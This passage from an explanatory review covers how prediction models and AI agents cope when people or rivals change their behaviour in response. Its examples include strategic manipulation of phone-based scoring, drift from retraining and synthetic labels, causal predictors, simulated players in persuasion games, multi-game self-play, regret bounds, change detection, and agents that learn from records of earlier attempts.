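The training therefore accounts for how people will respond to the rule. If c were the same for everyone, everyone would change their behaviour by the same amount, and lowering α would correct for it. But the researchers estimated that manipulation was twice as easy for people at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate as for people at the 10th, so someone who sends few texts might have a high income or might just find it easy to cut back. The adjusted method usually gives less weight to behaviours where these differences in ability add a lot of noise.

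One rule paid people up to 1,000 shillings for using their phones like someone with a high income. The standard version deducted 0.395 cents for each text and added 0.625 cents for each call. Given the estimated costs of changing these behaviors (0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls), a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts but make only 1.3 more calls. The adjusted version cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents and kept most of the reward for calls.

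In the last stage, the researchers randomly assigned people to standard or adjusted rules and showed some of them exactly how their rule worked. Across all the characteristics the rules tried to predict, showing people the rule reduced the standard rules' performance by 17% and the adjusted rules' performance by 6%.

The effects were smaller for income and intelligence, the two characteristics studied in most detail. Disclosure reduced the standard rules' accuracy by 3% for these two and barely affected the adjusted rules. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences between people in either characteristic, so the rules had little accuracy to lose. The disclosed income rules were also tested on fewer than 100 weekly observations each. A lender's applicants would have more at stake and might respond more strongly.

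Before anyone responded, the standard income rule was slightly more accurate than the adjusted one, with a typical error of $3.57 compared with $3.58. After disclosure, the standard rule's error rose to $3.68, while the adjusted rule's fell to $3.48. A developer who compared the rules only on old data would have chosen the wrong one.

### Why responses to one model do not settle responses to the next

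A record of how people responded to one model gives only one point on the distribution map. In the ticket example, sales from before the first forecast average $10 whether the response is 0.5 or 1.2, so the site can't tell from them whether retraining will settle. If the site then forecast $10 and sales averaged $15, it could infer a response of 0.5 and go straight to the stable forecast of $20. This assumes that sellers respond in proportion to the forecast, but they might ignore one that looked too high.

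Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation how badly retraining can go when each model learns only from people's responses to the previous model. The simulated people have three behaviours, and the most informative is also the easiest to change.

| Rule | Squared error on its training data | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.28 | 626 |
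| Retrained twice | 0.27 | 4,332 |
| Retrained three times | 3.07 | 619 |
| Adjusted, costs known | 9.16 | 1.94 |
| Adjusted, costs wrong | 6.89 | 10.83 |

The standard rule relies on the most informative behaviour, so people manipulate it. The retrained rule gives that behaviour little weight, so people stop manipulating it. The behaviour then looks reliable in the new data, and the next rule relies on it again. This cycle was still going after 1,000 rounds. The adjusted rule fits its training data worst but performs far better once people respond. It does much better than the standard rules even when the assumed costs of changing behaviour are double the true ones and ignore how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another.

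Simulated responses have the same limitation. If a developer simulates applicants who face version 1 of a model and trains version 2 on the results, the data show what people do under version 1. If version 2 also scores text messages, the developer needs to know how easily people can change the number they send, which a simulation of version 1 may not include. The developer can simulate responses to version 2 as well, but the result then depends on how hard the simulator assumes it is to change each behavior. That difficulty can also change after deployment. For example, a new service that sends automatic messages would make text counts much easier to inflate.

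People's experience with earlier models can also affect their behaviour. Once someone in the Kenyan experiment had seen the details of an income rule, the researchers stopped assigning that person to secret income rules, because what they had learned might influence how they behaved. Perdomo and colleagues' basic framework leaves this out, since it assumes that a given model always produces the same data.

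Experiments like the one in Kenya are slow and expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour. The guesses generally implied that the behaviours were easier to change than the experiment had found, and the implied difficulties had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured ones. In simulations, using the guesses improved one of two rules substantially and made the other slightly worse. Rough estimates can therefore be useful, but relying on them instead of measurements is risky.

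### Synthetic labels for applicants who adapt

Retraining also requires correct labels for the new data, which can be slow to collect. An experienced interviewer needs time to judge each job applicant, so a developer may let the current model label most of them. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) studied what happens when the people given these synthetic labels are adapting to the model.

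In the main example, a college trains a new classifier every year. Applicants see last year's classifier and improve their features if the improvement is worth the effort. The improvements are real, so some unqualified applicants become qualified. The college then adds last year's applicants, labeled by the classifier, to its training data, along with a smaller group of people labeled by human judges.

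Suppose the training data contain two qualified and two unqualified people. Four new applicants improve enough to meet the classifier's standard, so it labels them all as qualified, although only three are. Human judges add one qualified and one unqualified person. The share of people labelled as qualified has risen from 50% to 70%, so the next classifier will be more lenient.

Xie and Zhang prove that the expected acceptance rate rises every year and approaches 100% if human labels are scarce enough. The share of applicants who are qualified can fall after the first year, because a more lenient classifier gives them less reason to improve. If the human labels are accurate or too generous, the gap between the two rates then keeps growing. If the labels are too strict, the gap shrinks at first but may grow later.

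The same pattern appeared in experiments that added 2,000 model labels and 100 human ones each year. Two of the datasets were artificial, including one based on German credit records, and the third was a real credit-approval dataset that violated the theory's assumptions. All the experiments simulated the applicants' responses, so they don't show how quickly real applicants would cause this drift.

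Their remedy is to change how the model assigns labels. Applicants tend to improve just enough to be accepted, so many end up near the cutoff, where the classifier's predictions are uncertain. If it gives each of 100 such applicants a 60% chance of being qualified, the usual method labels all 100 as qualified. Xie and Zhang instead label each one as qualified with 60% probability. This stabilises the acceptance rate, but any bias in the human labels remains.

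The way the model assigns labels may also explain an apparent conflict with *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), which finds that a fairly small amount of real data keeps repeated language-model training stable even when synthetic data are abundant. Language models usually generate text by sampling from their predicted probabilities, which is similar to Xie and Zhang's remedy. If 5% of each new dataset is real and the rest reproduces the current model's probabilities, each round removes 5% of the remaining error, and about half the original error is gone after 14 rounds. By contrast, the college's usual method adds error in the same direction every year, and a small share of human labels may not offset it.

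Deployment can also change the standard for judging the data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies models whose outputs shape users' preferences. Those preferences then determine which outputs the developer keeps for retraining.

### Predicting from causes

A developer might avoid some of these problems by using only features that cause the outcome. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a car insurer that sets premiums using a car's safety features and colour, both of which are correlated with claims. Adding safety features lowers both the driver's premium and the chance of a claim, but picking a different colour lowers only the premium and makes the insurer's prediction less accurate.

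*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that a classifier based only on causes can classify without error under certain conditions. Suppose a borrower repays if income plus family support is at least $50,000. The support is either zero or $10,000, and the bank can't see it. The bank therefore can't tell whether applicants who earn between $40,000 and $50,000 would repay.

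The bank lends only to people who earn at least $50,000. If a loan is worth enough for people to raise their income by up to $10,000, everyone who earns $40,000 or more reaches the cutoff and repays. Everyone else stays below it and would have defaulted. This is a rare case in which stronger incentives do no damage. If loans become more valuable and people are willing to raise their income by up to $20,000, the rule still makes no errors, because everyone who reaches the cutoff can repay.

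The result holds only if applicants can and will improve enough. If they would raise their income by only $5,000, the bank would wrongly reject applicants who earn between $40,000 and $45,000 and have family support. In Góis and colleagues' simulations, when applicants could change only a little, the best classifier still used a feature that was merely correlated with the outcome.

Góis and colleagues prove that when outcomes are partly random, a causal classifier's loss after people adapt is bounded, while the loss of a classifier that uses every feature may be unbounded. But the causal classifier doesn't use the information in the other features, so it may be less accurate when people adapt only slightly.

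Kühne and colleagues recover some of that information with a predictor that uses both causes of the outcome and effects that people cannot manipulate. An insurer that wants to identify safe drivers could use police records of speeding, for example, but not a "careful driver" sticker. They prove that this predictor does at least as well as one based only on causes if people either try to maximise its error or weigh a more favourable prediction against what they must do to get it.

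Even this predictor can discard too much information. One of their examples can be set up so that a feature people can influence only indirectly matches a yes-or-no outcome at least 90% of the time, whatever people do. The predictor ignores this feature and always predicts 50%, so its average squared error is 0.25. A predictor that uses the feature can keep its error to 0.09 or less.

Manipulation can also be informative. Björkegren and colleagues construct a case in which, before deployment, a behaviour reveals nothing about who is qualified, but only qualified applicants can easily change it. Once the rule rewards the behaviour, it correctly identifies every qualified applicant. A developer who excluded every behaviour people can manipulate would lose this signal.

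It can also be hard to know what causes what. Kühne and colleagues tested their approach on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a controllable light source and several sensors. To lower the model's average prediction, a computer program chose among 49 ways of altering two of the sensors. The published causal diagram of the device appeared to leave out a hidden influence on the sensors. A predictor based on that diagram had a larger error than one that chose features by testing which relationships stayed the same across several training conditions. The light tunnel is a real physical system, but it contains no people, and its physical laws do not respond to incentives.

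Góis and colleagues and Kühne and colleagues assume that the process linking causes to the outcome stays the same after deployment, which limits how useful causal features are in a market. The assumption may be reasonable for a lender, because a higher income makes repayment easier whichever model the lender uses. It is less reasonable when the outcome is another agent's decision. In the auction example, the value a rival places on the item is a cause of its bid, but the fraction of that value it bids changes with the number of competitors.

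## Training on varied incentives and adapting after deployment

A developer who doesn't know how many competitors a bidder will face can train it in simulated auctions of varying sizes, or let it keep learning in the real market. Lanctot and colleagues took the first approach when they trained laser-tag agents against a mixture of policies. A developer can also combine either approach with an explicit model of behaviour, such as Manning and Horton's theory-based prompts or Björkegren and colleagues' estimates of manipulation costs.

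### Simulated customers and unfamiliar persuaders

In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023) tested varied simulation on real people's choices. They released a phone game in which a program plays a travel agent. In each of ten rounds, the program sees seven Booking.com reviews of a hotel, with their scores, and sends the player the text of one. The player then books the hotel or stays home. A hotel counts as good if its reviews average at least 8 out of 10. The player earns a point for booking a good hotel or avoiding a bad one, while the program gains from every booking.

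Each travel agent follows a fixed strategy. A greedy agent always sends the best review, while an honest one sends the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. Another sends the best review if the player booked last time and an average one otherwise. Shapira and colleagues listed all 1,179 strategies in which the agent answers at most two yes-or-no questions in a row, about the hotels and the player's earlier choices, before picking the best, average or worst review.

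One group of 210 people faced six strategies, and a second group of 35 faced six different ones. The two groups made 87,204 decisions in total. A model trained on the first group has to predict the decisions of the second, so both the people and the persuaders' strategies are new to it.

Unfamiliar persuaders made prediction slightly harder. A model trained on 34 people who had faced the same persuaders as the test players predicted 81.8% of decisions correctly, compared with 80.2% when the 34 people had faced the other set of persuaders.

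To prepare the model for new persuaders, Shapira and colleagues added simulated players, each facing six strategies drawn at random from the full list. A simulated player picks one of four ways to decide in each round:

- book if the travel agent's recent reviews matched the quality of the hotels
- book if a language model, reading only the review's text, estimates a score of at least 8
- choose at random
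- make the correct choice, as if the player had worked out the game

The first three start with equal probability and the fourth starts at zero. After each round, the probabilities of the first three usually fall slightly and the fourth's rises by the total they lose, reaching about 4% after ten rounds. This imitates practice, since real players also improved the longer they played, whichever persuader they faced.

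The table gives the accuracy of an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

| Training data | All decisions | Hard decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| People and simulated players | 83.6% | 60.8% |
| Simulated players only | 78.6% | not reported |

To find the hard decisions, the researchers trained 15 copies of the people-only model that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a decision as hard if the copies' predictions differed, which happened for 15% of decisions. A 7.1-point improvement on those decisions adds about one point overall, so the hard decisions account for nearly all of the gain.

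Selecting the cases where the people-only model is least certain makes that model look worse. Even on the decisions that were hard for the combined model, it scored 58.1% against the people-only model's 53.8%. The benefit is therefore real, but 7.1 points probably overstates it.

Simulated players were a poor replacement for people. Alone, they achieved 78.6%, barely above the 77.4% from a simple method that looks up how most people in the training data responded to the same review. Adding simulated players to a human dataset improved results about 30% as much as adding the same number of people would have.

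Shapira and colleagues then removed parts of the simulation to see which ones mattered. When simulated players did not improve with practice, their data neither helped nor harmed the model. The paper reports the other results as percentages of the full simulation's performance, but they make sense only as shares of its improvement. Players who relied on the persuader's record produced 71.5% of the improvement, those who relied on the review's text produced 70.9%, and those who used both produced 89.2%. Random choices alone produced 10.9%, and adding them to the other two strategies produced the full improvement.

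The random choices helped even though they made the simulated players less like people. When players used the review's text and improved with practice, their booking rates had a correlation of 0.79 with those of people with the same recent history. The full simulation's correlation was 0.65, but training on it produced a better predictor. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the randomness stops the predictor from relying too heavily on particular patterns.

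The six test persuaders also came from the list of 1,179. At the best ratio the researchers tried, four simulated players for each person, each pass through the data included about 5,000 simulated encounters, or about four for each strategy on the list. So the model had almost certainly trained on simulated reactions to the test persuaders. It is unknown how well it would predict people's reactions to a persuader outside the list, such as one that writes its own messages.

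### Language models as customers

In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the customer and trained predictors on their choices. Only the people were new in the test. The same six travel agents appeared in both training and testing, so the study did not test unfamiliar persuaders.

Under those conditions, the synthetic data worked well if they came from a good generator. Data from 512 players simulated by Qwen-2-72B gave 78.2% accuracy, slightly better than data from 110 people, and 4,096 players gave 79.1%. Data from Llama-3-8B gave about 72% with either 64 or 4,096 players. Three of the five language models produced worse training data than a method based only on how positive the current review sounded.

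The language models that reacted to past rounds as people do produced the most useful data, but those that reacted most like people to the tone of reviews tended to produce worse data. These findings are tentative because only five models were compared.

Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the 110 people's decisions turned it from the worst generator into the best, with an accuracy of 80.1%. But the resulting predictor was badly calibrated. Its stated probabilities differed from how often people booked by an average of 15 percentage points, and adding the original human data to the synthetic data reduced this gap to 8 points. Calibration matters when a policy acts on probabilities. For example, NewCleaner should enter the market only if the chance of a high price is above 59%.

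The study also includes a selling game with 90 versions, which differ in the product's value, the chance that it is good, and what the seller knows about the buyer. A predictor trained on 1,024 games between language models predicted human buyers better than one trained on 72 games with human buyers. This experiment comes closer to training on varied incentives, but every version in the human test had also appeared in the synthetic training data.

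### Training on several games

Researchers have tested policies on games that were absent from training. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model by self-play on tic-tac-toe, three-card Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. It trained one specialist for each game and a generalist on all three, then tested every model on those games and on a larger relative of each. In the table, 0 is the worst performance observed and 100 is the theoretical best. Scores in the competitive games are the average of the results from moving first and moving second.

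| Game | Generalist | Specialist in the most similar training game |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 40.1 | 50.8 |
| Small Hanabi | 54.3 | 55.6 |
| Connect Four (new) | 20.0 | 22.8 |
| Leduc poker (new) | 54.6 | 63.0 |
| Larger Hanabi (new) | 36.8 | 33.9 |

The generalist did worse than the relevant specialist in five of the six games, although it had trained on as much play of each game and three times as much in total. Its advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know in advance which game the model will play. Across all six games, the generalist averaged 43.1 and the specialists between 38.8 and 42.7. The poker specialist came close overall and was slightly ahead on the three new games (37.5 to 37.1).

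The mix of training games had large and puzzling effects. When Yuan and colleagues left out Hanabi and trained only on the two competitive games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, the score in Leduc poker fell from 54.6 to 30.0. A model trained on Kuhn poker alone scored 63.0. Adding tic-tac-toe seems to have lowered the score and adding Hanabi to have restored most of it, though chance differences between training runs may be responsible. Either way, a developer could not have predicted these results from the list of games.

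Variety in opponents also mattered. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed program scored 65.0 in that game, compared with 53.7 for a model trained against copies of itself, but the fixed program was also one of the test opponents. In Connect Four, the model trained against the fixed program scored 13.0, while the self-play model scored 22.8.

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. A model trained on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game beat single-game models on six of nine tests of mathematics, general reasoning and programming. The single-game models did better when the skill they had learned matched the test. The tests involve no opponents, so they provide little evidence about incentives.

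Training an agent longer on one environment does not replace training it on varied ones. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), doubling an agent's training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, raised its improvement on that puzzle from 35.7 to 68.4 points. The agent's success rate fell from 20.0% to 17.5% on household tasks and from 13.0% to 9.7% on science tasks, but rose from 34.0% to 36.9% on online shopping.

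### Choosing the range in advance

Varied training requires the developer to decide what might vary. Suppose a bidder trains for markets with either one rival or four, as in the auction example, and can't tell which market it is in. The best bid for a $100 item was $50 against one rival and $80 against four. Bidding $80 against one rival has a regret of $30, and bidding $50 against four has a regret of $12.37. Bidding $58 isn't the best bid in either market, but it limits the regret to about $8 in both.

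If the market has nine rivals, the best response is to bid $90 and earn $10. The compromise bid of $58 would earn about 80 cents. Training over a wider range would protect against this case, but would push the compromise bid further from the best bid in the one-rival market.

A bidder that can see the number of rivals doesn't need to compromise, because it can learn a different bid for each case. The generalist in *MARSHAL* could likewise learn a different strategy for each game, because its prompt identified the game. Its lower scores must have another cause, such as training on one game interfering with what it learned from another.

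### Learning while in use

Instead of settling on one bid, a bidder can spread its choices over several and gradually favour those that do best. The multiplicative-weights method gives each of K options a weight and picks options with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, every option has a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the method updates its weight w by

w ← w · e<sup>−ηℓ</sup>,

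where η sets the speed of learning. (Shapira and colleagues took the idea for their improving players from this method, but their players' weights change at random speeds and do not depend on results.)

Suppose the bidder gives equal weight to bidding $50 and $80 for a $100 item, and the highest rival bid is $60. The $50 bid would have earned nothing, so its loss is 1, and the $80 bid would have earned $20, so its loss is 0.8. With η = 0.5, the weights become 0.61 and 0.67, and the probability of bidding $80 next time rises from 50% to 52.5%.

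Let L be the bidder's expected total loss over T rounds, and L* the total loss of the single option that turns out to have been best. Then

L − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The proof compares the total weight of all options with the weight of the best one. The total starts at K. If the bidder's expected loss in a round is ℓ̄, that round multiplies the total by at most e<sup>−ηℓ̄ + η²/8</sup>, so after T rounds the total is at most K · e<sup>−ηL + η²T/8</sup>. The best option's weight is e<sup>−ηL*</sup>, which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound. The best choice of η makes the right-hand side √(T ln K / 2).

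Researchers call L − L* external regret. For a bidder choosing among eleven bids, from $0 to $100 in steps of $10, the bound is $10.95 per auction over 100 auctions and $1.10 over 10,000. By comparison, the bidder that kept bidding $50 against four rivals lost $12.37 per auction. The guarantee holds for any sequence of rival bids, but it is of little use until the bidder has taken part in many auctions. The bidder must also learn what every bid would have earned, so the auction must reveal the highest rival bid. If the bidder learns only the result of its own bid, the available guarantees are weaker, and they weaken faster as the number of possible bids grows.

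Earlier training can speed this up or slow it down. If the bidder starts by giving the best option probability p, then ln(1/p) replaces ln K in the bound. With η tuned for each p, the bound over 1,000 auctions is $1.86 per auction if p is one half, $3.46 if p is one in eleven, and $5.88 if p is one in a thousand. If p is zero, the bidder never finds the best option, because each update multiplies the current probability and so leaves it at zero. A bidder that learned by copying a market where nobody bid more than $50 could start with zero probability on every higher bid. Even a little variety in training can therefore help if the model will keep learning.

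The comparison with a single best option is less useful when the market changes partway through. Suppose the bidder faces one rival in 500 auctions for a $100 item, and then three more rivals arrive. Over those 500 auctions, bidding $50 would have earned $30 more per auction than bidding $80, or $15,000 in total. Once the new rivals arrive, bidding $80 earns $12.37 more per auction, so it needs about 1,200 further auctions to catch up. Giving less weight to old results shortens this delay but makes the bidder react more to luck.

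### When rivals respond to the learner

The bound also takes the rivals' actions as given, ignoring how they would have responded to different behaviour. In the earlier pricing example, a seller earns 10 a week by keeping the high price, or 520 over 52 weeks. Undercutting earns 12 in the first week and 7 a week after that. If the rival's recorded prices stayed fixed, always undercutting would earn 52 × 12 = 624, so the external regret of keeping the high price is 104. But because the rival would respond, undercutting would actually earn 12 + 51 × 7 = 369.

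The seller that does undercut earns 369, which is 151 less than it could have earned. Its external regret is still zero, because no fixed price would have done better against the prices its rival charged. A learner that reduces external regret can therefore give up a profitable arrangement, though its customers would be better off. When rivals respond, measuring regret properly requires an estimate of what they would have done, the same forecasting problem the developer faced before deployment.

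### Detecting a change and deciding whether to retrain

Discarding old results or retraining on new ones makes sense only if the incentives have changed, but a run of bad luck can look like such a change. Suppose a bidder normally wins 30% of its auctions. Even if nothing has changed, it will win three or fewer out of 20 auctions about 11% of the time. A developer who retrained after every such result would mostly be responding to noise.

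A standard remedy is the cumulative-sum test, which adds up evidence across auctions. Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall in the win rate from 30% to 15%. A loss is more likely at the lower rate, so each loss adds ln(0.85/0.70) = 0.19 to a running score. Each win adds ln(0.15/0.30) = −0.69. The score never goes below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later decline. If the alarm threshold is 9.2, false alarms will be at least 10,000 auctions apart on average. After a real fall to 15%, the test takes about 150 auctions to raise an alarm. At the same threshold, a test designed to detect a smaller fall, from 30% to 25%, would take about 1,500.

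After an alarm, the developer still has to find the cause. The bidder may be winning less because rivals have changed how they bid, or because more of the items on sale are ones that rivals value highly. The developer can separate the two by comparing auctions for similar items before and after the alarm. If rivals bid differently for the same kind of item, their incentives or their knowledge of the market may have changed.

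Some changes go unnoticed because the model's results don't get worse. When the only rival in the auction example left, the model kept winning the $100 item with its usual $50 bid. Occasional low test bids would reveal the change. With the rival present, a $10 bid wins 20% of the time, so four $10 bids in a row would all win only 0.16% of the time. Each test bid costs $32 on average while the rival is present, or 32 cents per auction if the model makes one test bid every hundred auctions.

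Suppose the fall from 30% to 15% is real, and the bidder's average profit per auction has dropped from $6 to $2. The best response in the new conditions would earn $3, so the regret is $1 per auction. Retraining costs $1,000 and recovers 80 cents of that dollar. It takes 150 auctions to detect the change and 600 more to collect new data. The retrained bidder then needs 1,250 auctions to earn back the $1,000, so retraining pays only if the new conditions last more than 2,000 auctions.

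A developer who assumed the whole $4 drop was recoverable would expect to gain $3.20 per auction and earn back the cost in 313 auctions. The calculation therefore depends on a good estimate of the attainable return, which the developer can get by trying different bids in a small share of auctions. If rivals adjust to the retrained bidder, the gain may also shrink before it covers the cost.

Retraining can also leave a model with fewer strategies to try after the next change. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models by reinforcement learning on puzzles with unfamiliar layouts. One model's success rate on a single Sokoban attempt rose from 16.3% to 25.6%. But its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%, because its attempts had become more alike.

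The researchers got better results by first teaching the model to describe the puzzle's current state and predict the next one. After the same reinforcement learning, the success rate was 59.8% with one attempt and 69.5% with eight. In a market, the next state also depends on what rivals do, so a model that learned to predict it under the old incentives might have to relearn it under the new ones.

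### Agents that learn from their own records

Language-model agents can also adapt without retraining, by consulting a record of earlier attempts. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 20 new text games whose rules the agents had to discover by playing. In ten of the games, the characters, menus or layouts can change from one attempt to the next while the rule stays the same. For comparison, the researchers also ran these ten games without these changes.

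The table shows how many points each model's score rose per attempt, on average, over ten attempts. A score of 100 is the best known or estimated result for a game.

| Model | Same instance each time | New instance each time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
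| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 3.72 | 1.78 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the instance stayed the same and second slowest when it changed. A developer who tested only on repeated instances would have ranked it first. (The figures measure improvement, not skill, and a model that starts well has less room to improve. Qwen's cover nine of the ten games.)

One game shows how an agent can remember what worked without knowing why. The agent serves dishes to a king with fixed, hidden tastes, and the menu changes each time. In three of its first five attempts in one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had accepted some first-listed dishes and rejected others. In its saved notes, it described a policy of always choosing the dish in the same position. In another run, Claude Opus 5 compared the accepted and rejected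 dishes, worked out a condition with five features, and repeatedly scored 100 by finding dishes on new menus that met it.

In a game about pleasing a boss, Opus 5 likewise used what it had learned about earlier bosses from the objects on their desks, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Li and colleagues present these runs as illustrations and do not estimate how common either behaviour is.

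Agents were also slower than people to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. In games that did not change, the three best human players of each game followed a drop in score with a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents based on Opus 5. Li and colleagues also report that the best people's peak scores averaged 84.3, against 81.8 for the best agent. That comparison favours people, because it uses the best of 21 to 30 players in each game but averages an agent's peaks over three trials. The average participant's peak was 43.6.

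How an agent stored its experience affected how fast it learned. When instances changed, Opus 5 gained 2.88 points per attempt with full transcripts of earlier games in its prompt, but only 1.07 with a method that used those transcripts to rewrite its instructions. In a gem-combining game, after one combination failed, that method wrote an instruction never to try a whole class of others, including one that would have worked.

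Full transcripts have an advantage in these games because the hidden rule never changes, so old evidence stays valid. The king's tastes also do not react to what the agent serves, whereas a competitor might change its prices in response to an agent's actions. Xu and colleagues found that a longer record of past successes made agents fail more often after a tool's rules changed. An agent in a market would need to keep its records and mark which ones predate the change in incentives.
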